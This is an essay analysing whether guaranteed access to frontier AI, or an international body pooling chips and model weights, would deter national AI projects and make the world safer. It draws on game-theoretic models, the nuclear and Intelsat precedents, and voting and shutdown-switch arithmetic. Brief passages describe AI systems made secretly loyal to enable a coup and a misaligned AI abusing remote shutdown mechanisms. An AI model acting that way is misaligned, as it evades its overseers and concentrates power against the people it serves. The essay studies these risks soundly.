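A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what a guarantee would have to achieve. Suppose frontier AI is worth V to a state, and the state expects to receive a fraction p of that value if it relies on outside access. If it builds its own system, it gets a fraction q of V, because the system may fall short of the frontier. It also gains B from owning the system, which covers things like secrecy, a domestic industry and prestige, and it pays a cost C. The state relies on access when

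pV ≥ qV + B − C.

If V = 100, q = 0.8, B = 10 and C = 60, building is worth 80 + 10 − 60 = 30, so the state builds only if p is below 0.3. Even fairly unreliable access would persuade it not to build. But if secrecy is so important that B = 80, building is worth 100, and the state builds even when p is 0.9.

The table applies the same formula to five imaginary states, with V = 100 for all of them.

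| State | q | B | C | Value of building | When it relies on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI power | 1.0 | 80 | 60 | 120 | Never |
| Middle power that needs secrecy | 0.8 | 80 | 60 | 100 | Only if access is perfect |
| Middle power that wants an AI industry | 0.8 | 40 | 60 | 60 | If p is at least 0.6 |
| Middle power that mainly wants to use AI | 0.8 | 10 | 60 | 30 | If p is at least 0.3 |
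| Poorer state | 0.3 | 10 | 150 | −110 | Always |

If a guarantee raised p from 0.5 to 0.9, only the middle power that wants an industry would change its decision. The leading power and the state that needs secrecy would still build, and the other two would not have built anyway. The number of states a guarantee could dissuade depends on how many are near their threshold, which nobody has measured.

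States are harder to dissuade from building their own AI when they can build it together. If five middle powers that mainly want to use AI split the cost of 60 equally, each pays 12, and building is worth 78 to each of them. They would then rely on outside access only if p were at least 0.78, up from 0.3.

A national project may also be unreliable, because it probably needs foreign chips. If the state that mainly wants to use AI expects to lose 30 percent of its own system's value to interruptions in chip supply, building is worth only 6 to it. A supplier could discourage national projects by threatening to withhold chips, but this coercion would give the state another reason to distrust the supplier's promises.

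The formula also leaves out a cheap middle option, in which a state relies on guaranteed access but keeps a small team and some chips so that it could start its own project later. Many governments would probably do this whatever a custodian promised.

### Why a leader would share

The leading country also has to find the bargain worthwhile, both at the start and as its lead changes. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines this with a mathematical model of two states in a technology race.

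In each round of the model, a state decides whether to do research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race, gives the winner a lasting benefit and does the loser lasting harm. Until then, the states split the benefits of what they both know, while the leader keeps all the benefits of what it alone knows.

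Instead of racing, the leader and the laggard can make a deal. The laggard stops its research, and every time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

Whether the deal holds depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If ordinary advances bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up, sometimes even without a deal. If the benefits are moderate and the stakes of winning are high, the deal may hold only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race. At two discoveries, both sides prefer the deal. At three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing because it will probably win anyway.

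Lower stakes do not always make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing in this example to a quarter, the laggard would have accepted the deal at any gap, but the leader no longer had enough reason to offer it.

The leader could also pay the laggard instead of sharing knowledge, which works in some cases but fails in others. A paid laggard stops advancing while the leader continues, until the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the money at the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard keeps its position relative to the leader and could resume the race at any time.

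This is a warning for an AI pool that offers only remote access. Stafford and Trager mention such access in a footnote as another way to compensate a laggard but do not model it. Remote access seems closer to payment than to shared knowledge, because users get answers without learning how to build the model. As the users' own skills fell behind, the supplier would have less to lose by cutting them off. A custodian with its own copies of the weights would make a cutoff less harmful, but it would still depend on the supplier for the next model.

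The model has only two players and treats knowledge as a single quantity. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects that knowledge consists of evidence and a way of interpreting it, so how knowledge is shared matters as well as how much. The objection is fair, since a leader could technically keep its promise by sharing many discoveries that were of little use to anyone.

Both sides also need some way to notice cheating, although Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes survive when one side cannot observe the other at all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rivals who agree to slow down together, and finds that both may still end up racing whenever a rival can speed up unnoticed for a while. Outside evaluators who see a developer's internal work would shorten the time before cheating is noticed, which makes a slower pace possible under more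 conditions. A pool that gave access in exchange for restraint would need similar monitoring inside its members' own laboratories.

There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) predicted that unsafe choices would depend on the level of risk and on each participant's attitude to risk, but neither prediction held up. Further analysis, which was not planned in advance, suggested that participants reacted to what their opponent had done and to whether they were ahead or behind. If governments behave the same way, access that eases the fear of falling behind could make them more careful. But participants in an experiment are a poor guide to how a defence ministry would act.

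### The nuclear record

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known attempt at such a trade. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading to new countries. Many of those countries, including several that US intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. As Stafford and Trager recount, the superpowers revised the text, and Article IV now promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses.

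About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Civilian aid may be one reason the rest don't, but many of them were also protected by a nuclear-armed ally. Some scholars also doubt that Washington saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a trade of civilian technology for a promise not to build weapons. But Stafford and Trager cite a 2020 study in which Gibbons found that the prospect of civilian technology did persuade some states to join. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers helped only countries that accepted non-proliferation agreements.

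The same aid may have helped some countries towards a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Brown and Kaplow reached a similar conclusion in 2014 about technical assistance from the IAEA.

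These studies show a correlation, which has other possible explanations. The ambition may come before the aid, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help. According to Stafford and Trager, Fuhrmann also found that joining the NPT makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. In 2017 the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes increase technical skill, but they also make secret work easier to detect and sanctions more costly. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate about whether the IAEA system has done more harm than good.

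Civilian nuclear agreements cover equipment and know-how as well as fuel, so Fuhrmann's finding is more relevant to sharing chips, weights or training methods than to remote access. His result about security threats may be the most useful for AI, because the states with the most dangerous neighbours are likely to value secrecy and control most.

Individual countries have gone both ways:

- The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, of the kind that Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, calls the "Gold Standard", and buys its reactor fuel abroad.
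- Iran kept enriching uranium although Russia supplied the fuel for its only nuclear power station, and it boasted of having everything it needed for a bomb, as the IAEA's Rafael Grossi recalled in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*.
- South Korea, a US ally with a large nuclear industry, sought American consent to enrich and reprocess, according to Varnum, in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, on the grounds that it was an advanced nuclear state and an emerging exporter.

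South Korea is probably the closest parallel to a middle power with AI ambitions. It had no shortage of fuel, and its main argument was about its industry and standing, so a more reliable fuel supply would not have answered it.

The LEU Bank adds almost nothing to this evidence. A state that dropped its enrichment plans because the bank existed would not need to apply for uranium, so nobody could tell from the bank's records whether it had ever had such plans. Commercial suppliers were also already serving most reactor owners before the bank opened. It would be stronger evidence if a government had seriously considered building an enrichment plant and then cited the bank as a reason for abandoning the idea.

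### Ten years without a rival satellite system

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his plan, is a better test, because its members did postpone building their own systems. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that European governments first considered threatening the United States with a rival network, but realised their technology was not good enough and decided to negotiate for the best terms they could get.

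Those terms were generous. Members received satellite service, a return on their investment, free use of all inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Their companies also won contracts in proportion to each country's investment, if their bids were competitive. In the illustrative formula, Intelsat offered its members reliable access (p) and some of the benefits of ownership (B).

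Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union founded a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. In 1973 new agreements reduced American control and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. National satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional networks followed in the 1980s.

The Europeans joined mainly because they could not yet build a good alternative, and rivals appeared once they could. A similar arrangement for AI might therefore delay new frontier projects without preventing them. Even a few years' delay could be useful if developers and governments spent the time on safety. But Forethought itself expects AGI to be much more important militarily than communications satellites, which would give governments a stronger reason to want their own.

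### National and joint AI programmes

Many governments were already investing in their own AI when foreign models were easy to get. OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states completely from ChatGPT in January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues. The EU's plans for AI gigafactories, the UK's promise of a twenty-fold increase in computing capacity and India's programme to build applications on open models all predate the American cut-off of June 2026. These governments either expected access to become less reliable or wanted things that access does not provide. But most of this spending supports researchers, companies and local applications, so it does not show that the governments intended to build frontier models.

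The cut-off should have made ownership more attractive, but its effect is hard to see so far. In late October 2026, Winter-Levy and his colleagues described foreign governments as scrambling to respond. Some wanted to build national models or pool their resources, while others preferred to adopt AI quickly or seek leverage in the supply chain. Many had not yet made a serious move. Less than five months had passed since the cut-off, and a new data centre takes about two years to build, so it is too early to conclude that these governments have decided to rely on access.

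A government worries about when it loses access to AI as well as for how long. A supplier is most likely to stop service during a political or military crisis, which may be when the customer needs AI most. If p counted only days of service, it would miss this. Customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days, or about 5 percent of a year, so p would still be 0.95 for that year, well above most of the thresholds in the illustrative table.

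*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a joint programme. It urges "bridge powers", countries with strong research but too little money for a frontier project of their own, to build frontier models together. It argues that adopting American or Chinese systems would make these countries dependent on suppliers that can take their data, restrict service or impose worse terms, while holding back would leave them behind economically and militarily.

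Abecassis and colleagues compare a partnership with three alternatives. Importing closed models is cheap at first but leaves a country vulnerable to losing access. Open models reduce this dependence but lag behind the frontier. National champions, AI companies backed by their governments, duplicate one another's spending and still fall behind. A partnership could share the costs and attract talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

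The Blueprint's own figures show how difficult this would be. It projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, while the EU has committed just over €20 billion to its computing sites. That would roughly pay for one such cluster, but not for the next one or for the many experiments behind each new model. Abecassis and colleagues accept that keeping up would probably take much more money, and suggest betting on new methods that need less computing power. They also expected five gigafactories by 2027, but under EuroHPC's current plan these may not open until 2028.

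A bridge-power partnership would be an access pool owned by its customers. It could persuade members to give up their separate national projects, but it would also add a frontier project to those in the United States and China. Its effect on the race would depend on how many of those national projects would otherwise have reached the frontier. If none would have, as the Blueprint's cost estimates suggest, the partnership would add a competitor.

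A guaranteed American supply would give the Blueprint's supporters reliable access, but it would probably not satisfy them, because they also want influence over global rules, stronger armed forces and a larger share of the profits. Threatening to build their own frontier AI may still be useful to them. MacAskill's Forethought plan lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that allies could use to bring the United States into a shared project. As in Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard that could plausibly build its own system would get a better offer.

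### How much the frontier is worth

A guarantee of frontier access is valuable only if frontier models are much better than open or other cheap models. Winter-Levy and his colleagues call this difference the "frontier premium". They combine it with the speed of progress to describe four possible futures for middle powers.

In the future called "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. Leading developers stop others from imitating their models, the American lead grows, and security agencies restrict the most powerful systems. A guarantee would then be worth the most to customers, but the United States would also have the strongest reasons to refuse or break it. Countries would therefore do better to negotiate guarantees earlier, when Washington would give up less by making them.

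If the premium is small, a guarantee matters much less. Suppose V in the illustrative formula now stands only for the extra value of frontier AI over free models, and falls from 100 to 20. For the state that mainly wants to use AI, building is worth 16 + 10 − 60 = −34, so it has no reason to build even without a guarantee. For the state that needs secrecy, building is worth 16 + 80 − 60 = 36, which is more than perfect access could offer, so it would build even with a guarantee.

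Open-weight models already meet many ordinary needs. They trail the frontier by several months, but a school translating documents or an office sorting applications can usually wait that long. The first challenge Dennis and colleagues list is that sharing schemes may be redundant, because competition may spread AI without them. They noted in early 2025 that most of the world could use free models near the frontier.

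The Blueprint gives reasons not to rely on open-weight models. Some licences forbid certain uses, and Meta's Llama licence bars most military ones. More seriously, governments may stop developers from publishing weights as models become more dangerous, which would widen the gap between open and frontier models just when frontier models became most valuable. Cyber defence is another exception to the view that slightly old models are good enough, because a defender whose model is six months behind may face an attacker with the newest one.

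Another argument against reliance has little to do with interruptions. Some experts cited by Dennis and colleagues see dependence on foreign AI as a form of subordination. A country whose tax office, schools and courts run on another country's models has accepted someone else's choices about what those models should refuse, favour or leave out. The Blueprint points out that citizens cannot switch to another provider of public services. The supplier can also ask for political favours, much as oil exporters have done. If the supplier later withdraws, the recipient may be worse off than if it had never accepted the offer.

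A guarantee of supply does not answer this objection, because a reliable service can still be under foreign control. Open weights answer part of it, since a country can retrain a model to suit its own laws and languages. A vote in the organisation that runs the pool would answer another part, if that vote had real influence over decisions. Building a national model is also only a partial answer, because the Blueprint concedes that its partnership would still depend on chips from American companies.

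### Which states might change their plans

The United States and China are unlikely to give up building frontier AI in exchange for guaranteed access. Both can afford to build it and expect large military and economic advantages from owning it. In Stafford and Trager's terms, a close second has little reason to accept a deal. China appears to be fairly close, since its open models trail the frontier by months. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might offer rivals limited benefits to reassure them, but expect this to be politically harder than sharing with friends.

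A guarantee could realistically influence only middle powers. The offer would have to include more than continuous service, such as isolated machines for confidential work, the right to adapt models, contracts for members' companies and a say in major decisions. Each would reduce the extra value of a national project. Intelsat used several of these incentives and discouraged rivals for about a decade.

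Most poorer states could not afford a frontier project anyway, so guaranteed access would do little to dissuade them from building one. They struggle to use AI at all. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model in early 2025 cost about $18 a month, or 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, but there has been little financial help so far. The US export bank approved less than $8 million in financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

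A pool could still be worth joining for these countries, and they could offer support for common safety rules in return, which is the exchange O'Keefe and Ho and colleagues have in mind. It would depend on the benefits arriving, and the record of foreign aid is discouraging. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 percent of national income.

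## Would gathering chips and models under one body make the world safer?

A body that only guarantees access can be fairly small. The most ambitious plans would instead put most of the world's frontier AI under one international organisation, mainly for safety. Such an organisation could stop frontier training almost everywhere at once, which no ordinary supplier could do. But anyone who robbed it, attacked it or took it over would also gain far more.

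### The case for gathering

Fewer sites are easier to guard. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5 percent chance per year of having their best weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 19 percent. A single project with equally good security would have a 5 percent chance, and it could spend all four security budgets on one set of defences. The real gain would be smaller, because spies who now divide their efforts among four targets would concentrate on one.

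A single project could also pause more easily. A developer that stops work today mostly helps its competitors. MacAskill's plan for Forethought therefore calls for at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that the project could slow down once AI began to speed up its own improvement. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The project could also work on less dangerous uses first and ban the worst ones.

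A pause is safe only while everyone outside the project is well behind or has stopped too. The best open models trail the closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so a much longer pause would let outsiders catch up unless the ban on outside training held.

Shared control could also stop any one state from having sole control of AGI. MacAskill expects democracies in a coalition to insist on checks, because each would fear what the others might do. Belfield argues that a joint project would frighten rivals less, since a government could hardly persuade its allies and several companies to join a surprise attack in secret. The project would have to tell its members when a large training run was due and how much computing power it would use, and it could share some of this information with rivals to reassure them.

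MacAskill tentatively concludes that an international project is the best feasible option. His main doubts are that, compared with well-regulated private companies, it would be a very unusual kind of organisation, might make slower and worse decisions, and would concentrate power.

### Concentration of power

Sastry and colleagues discuss a joint AI project as one possible use of compute policy, but warn that it could be among the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history. In the worst case, an oppressive or illegitimate government could gain a monopoly on the technology. They also note that centralised power has in the past entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and led to bad economic decisions. They see no widespread agreement on how to govern such an organisation.

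Belfield answers that power over frontier AI is already concentrated and that rising costs will concentrate it further whatever governments do. But he accepts that going from perhaps four projects to one would concentrate it even more. Four developers can try different methods and expose one another's mistakes. If a single project chose a flawed approach to training, nobody else would have a similarly capable model for comparison.

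Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is less likely than a government project or an international consortium to become a world government in practice, because the company's own government can monitor it and starts with far more force. A consortium of the most powerful governments would have no stronger government overseeing it.

The body's own leaders could be a danger too. People who seize power normally need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could do some of the work those people do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to build weapons, break into military systems or plan a takeover. A chief executive could also make AI systems secretly loyal to them. The director of an international body, or a few of its senior engineers, would have similar opportunities.

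To guard against this, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separating the staff who monitor risks from those who manage them, and planning how to respond to internal power grabs. Monitors who report to the director would do little to restrain a director who tried to seize power, so member governments should appoint at least some monitors and receive their reports directly.

A body's founding rules could also become hard to change. MacAskill's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, with permanent rules due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. He borrows this approach from Intelsat. Its members reduced American control when they renegotiated its rules, but by then the Europeans could threaten to launch their own satellites. Members of an AGI project that had stopped their own frontier training would have much less bargaining power.

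The body could limit its power by exempting ordinary computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The exemption would protect the privacy of people with laptops and games consoles but would do little to spread control over frontier AI.

### What an attacker would gain

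Anyone who seized the LEU Bank would have 60 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. Most governments could do little with them except have them made into enough fuel for one reactor core. A state with its own enrichment plant would gain more, but it would still have to enrich the uranium further and build a weapon, and everyone else would have warning because the store would be empty.

Anyone who seized a frontier pool could put its AI agents to work the same day they obtained the operators' cooperation or passwords. By the earlier estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a site with 48,000 chips can run about 460,000 agents. They could be searching for flaws in other countries' software before the remaining members had agreed on a response.

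An attacker who could not capture a pool might still destroy it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. The World Economic Forum (2026) calls this the first time in modern conflict that large commercial data centres became explicit targets. It adds that cloud companies design their services to survive failed components, which is much easier than surviving missile strikes.

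Data centres are difficult to hide, and Brookings notes that damage to cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline even if the chips are not hit. Operators can reinforce buildings, jam drones or buy air defences, but these measures are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that the largest AI sites will become strategic targets.

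Lost data centres would also be harder to replace if one body held most of the world's frontier computing power. *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (Axios, 2026) cites experts who say US security agencies already have little spare capacity to replace lost data centres, particularly in wartime. If a single organisation ran nearly everything, its members could not turn to other suppliers.

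International ownership might deter some attackers, since a strike would hurt many countries. But Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported US military and intelligence work. A pool that served one member's armed forces could lose its neutral status in the same way, which is another reason to keep military users out.

The host state could take control of the site without using force. Brookings warns that governments hosting American data centres abroad may have legal powers to demand data or change how a site operates. They also gain political leverage, because moving a data centre is slow and expensive. An international body would face the same risks.

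Spreading the holdings over several countries helps protect them against attack but makes theft easier. Suppose each site has a 2 percent chance per year of being destroyed and a separate 2 percent chance of having its weights stolen. With one site, the body has a 2 percent chance of losing all its computing power in a given year. With five equal sites, the chance of losing at least one rises to nearly 10 percent, but each loss removes only a fifth of the total, and losing all five in one year is very unlikely unless a single war reaches them all. If every site holds the same weights, the chance of theft also rises to nearly 10 percent, and a single theft exposes all the weights. The body could reduce this problem by keeping its newest weights at one or two sites and running older models at the rest.

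### Who could act alone, and who could block

Each of the proposed safeguards has to prevent one member from taking control without letting another stop legitimate work.

Weighted votes do this poorly in MacAskill's plan. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could make every ordinary decision alone and block any major one, which needs two-thirds. The other founders' main protection is the six-founder rule, which the treaty text leaves out. Under that text, two-thirds of the votes would also be enough to amend the treaty, including its voting rules.

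Other voting systems would weaken American control, but Belfield thinks that consensus, one vote per state, and a mix of equal votes and votes based on funding, as at the International Monetary Fund, all risk either deadlock or a majority against the United States. The United States is therefore least likely to accept the rules that would restrain it best. A vote also would not physically stop a host that ignored the result.

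Spreading the sites across several countries would limit what any one host could seize. But MacAskill would put half of the computing power in the United States. If the other eight founders shared the rest equally, each would have 6.25 percent. A US government that seized the sites on its territory would have by far the largest cluster, while any other host would gain little by doing the same. A more even division would be safer but less efficient. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was split between separate locations.

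Shutdown switches could make seized sites useless. MacAskill does not specify how many founders must agree to shut down a site, and the number matters a great deal. Suppose each of nine founders has a 5 percent chance per year of wanting a shutdown for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute, and a 60 percent chance of supporting a justified one. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

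| Founders needed for a shutdown | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance that a justified shutdown happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 97% |
| 6 | Under 0.001% | 48% |

Requiring three founders to agree works well in this example, while the two-thirds rule that MacAskill uses for decrypting weights would fail about half the time. But allies influence one another, so real decisions would not be independent. If one powerful member could persuade or intimidate the rest, the chance of a justified shutdown would be lower than in the table.

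The switches would also have to work on machines that a hostile host physically controls. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, could use a remote shutdown mechanism to disable computing infrastructure. They also see a risk in requiring several parties to approve a training run before it starts, much as locks on nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person. This would prevent one party from acting alone, but it would give every party with a veto enormous power over useful work.

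Some plans rely on force as a last resort. The proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would place its data centres far from cities, partly so that states could attack them if the organisation fell into the wrong hands. States could attack without a vote, but only those with suitable weapons could do so, and any of them could use the threat to stop work they disliked. The organisation would also have to leave its sites vulnerable to its members' missiles while protecting them from everyone else's. An attack might come too late, after somebody had copied the weights.

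Requiring about a third of the members to agree to a shutdown, and spreading the sites fairly evenly, looks like the best of these options. It still depends on hardware that nobody has shown would work under a hostile state's control, and on the United States accepting a smaller share of the sites than it could demand.

### Who hands over first

Before any of these safeguards could operate, states would have to give up the chips and models they already hold. The first country to do so would take the greatest risk, because the others might then change their minds.

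The talks of 1946 broke down partly over the order in which each side would make concessions. Baruch's plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until later stages. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have left partway through after giving up little. The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order and required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) writes that Moscow knew the Americans would refuse this demand.

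Researchers at RAND, whose study Hatz reviews, attribute the Soviet refusal to fear of permanent American dominance. They think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Zaidi and Dafoe think the 1946 talks would probably have failed for other reasons too, including deep mistrust and both sides' use of the negotiations for propaganda. Both sides kept working on bombs in the meantime, and the United States had more than 100 when the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

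AI has a similar imbalance. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. The table shows the percentage of the world total each country would keep after the first stage of a handover under three possible rules.

| First stage | US hands over | China hands over | US keeps | China keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives up half of what it has | 37.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
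| Each gives up the same amount | 15 | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| The US comes down to China's level first | 60 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Under the first rule, the United States would still have five times as much computing power as China and could withdraw while still ahead. The second would leave China with nothing. The third would require the United States to give up 80 percent of its computing power before China gave up any. The American government does not own most of these chips, and Belfield estimates that buying out the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars.

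Governments could avoid much of this problem by pooling new chips instead of existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If that growth continued and all new chips went to one body, that body would hold about 85 percent of the total after two years, without anyone handing over the chips they already had. Belfield's plan moves in this direction by having manufacturers sell their newest chips to the joint project first.

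An international body could take custody of chips but not of knowledge. A country that gave it all its new chips would keep its engineers, its training methods and copies of its existing models. If the arrangement collapsed, the country that had been ahead would restart with most of its advantage intact. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the 1946 American proposal on which Baruch based his plan, partly addressed the same fear by spreading atomic plants among countries so that a breakdown would leave a balance between them. An AI body would have to spread skills as well as sites, and the leading countries would strongly resist that.

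### Would the United States and China both join?

Belfield calls a joint US–China project "neither feasible nor desirable", largely because of the risk of espionage. He mentions Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs had to be recruited into an American project, whereas a joint project would give both countries' staff a legitimate reason to be near the weights.

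But leaving China out could also be dangerous. Belfield thinks a rival that could not win the race would have to accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten escalating action, from sanctions and cyberattacks to strikes. The inspections and test results he would offer China probably would not reassure it while export controls kept it from buying the best chips.

Supporters of global membership argue that a strong coalition of allies might use its lead instead of seeking a wider agreement, and so provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. If both powers belonged to the body, neither would need to race the other, and a pause would cover nearly all frontier work. Sastry and colleagues describe how rivals could start, by increasing their contributions step by step and holding back if another member causes concern. As the shared investment grows, members are less likely to be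 able to afford a secret project of the same size. Belfield co-wrote that paper but opposed a joint project with China later the same year.

MacAskill takes a middle position. China could join his organisation but would not be a founder, because he presumes the United States would not accept it as one. He accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate, but thinks it would be less feasible and more likely to get stuck in the Security Council.

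The American order of June 2026 suggests that even this middle position is a long way off. A government that kept commercial models from its allies' citizens is unlikely to entrust its best model weights to a body with Chinese members. For now, agreements that let each power check the other's separate projects seem more realistic than joint ownership.

### Undeclared chips and hidden projects

A body meant to control frontier AI has to hold most of it. Pausing development would achieve little if a secret project continued, and members who suspected such a project would be reluctant to pause.

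Enough chips are already outside official control to make this a serious concern. Epoch AI's median estimate is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips could reach the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP limit in MacAskill's treaty in about 45 days. They probably belong to many different owners, so nobody could easily use them all for one training run. But a government that gathered a sixth of them could finish the same run in about nine months.

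A hidden project would also gain on a body that had paused. Suppose the body holds 95 percent of the world's AI computing power, 19 times as much as a secret project with the other 5 percent. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the secret project could match the body's last model in a little under three years without obtaining another chip. Progress might be slower during a pause, because researchers need computing power to test new methods, but the body could not count on that slowdown.

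Tighter control gives states more reason to hide their computing power. Sastry and colleagues expect states that lose access to the best chips to smuggle them, combine larger numbers of weaker ones and eventually build a separate supply chain. Better methods for spreading training over many sites would also make secret clusters harder to find. A government that wanted to avoid one large, visible data centre might accept a roughly twofold slowdown, as in the experiment Belfield cites.

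A small supply bank does not have this problem, because its value does not depend on its share of the total. The LEU Bank's uranium would be just as useful to a stranded customer if another country had a secret store. Similarly, a pool of 48,000 chips could keep hospitals' AI services running however many chips somebody else was hiding. If its suppliers' governments allowed it, the pool could open with whichever states wanted to join, and no member would have to give up its own chips first.

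A small pool is less attractive to someone who wants computing power, but its size doesn't reduce the incentive to steal weights, because a copy of a frontier model is worth as much to a thief whether it comes from a small site or a huge one. A supply bank could lower this risk by holding only models that open ones had almost matched, though its members would then have to accept being some months behind the frontier.
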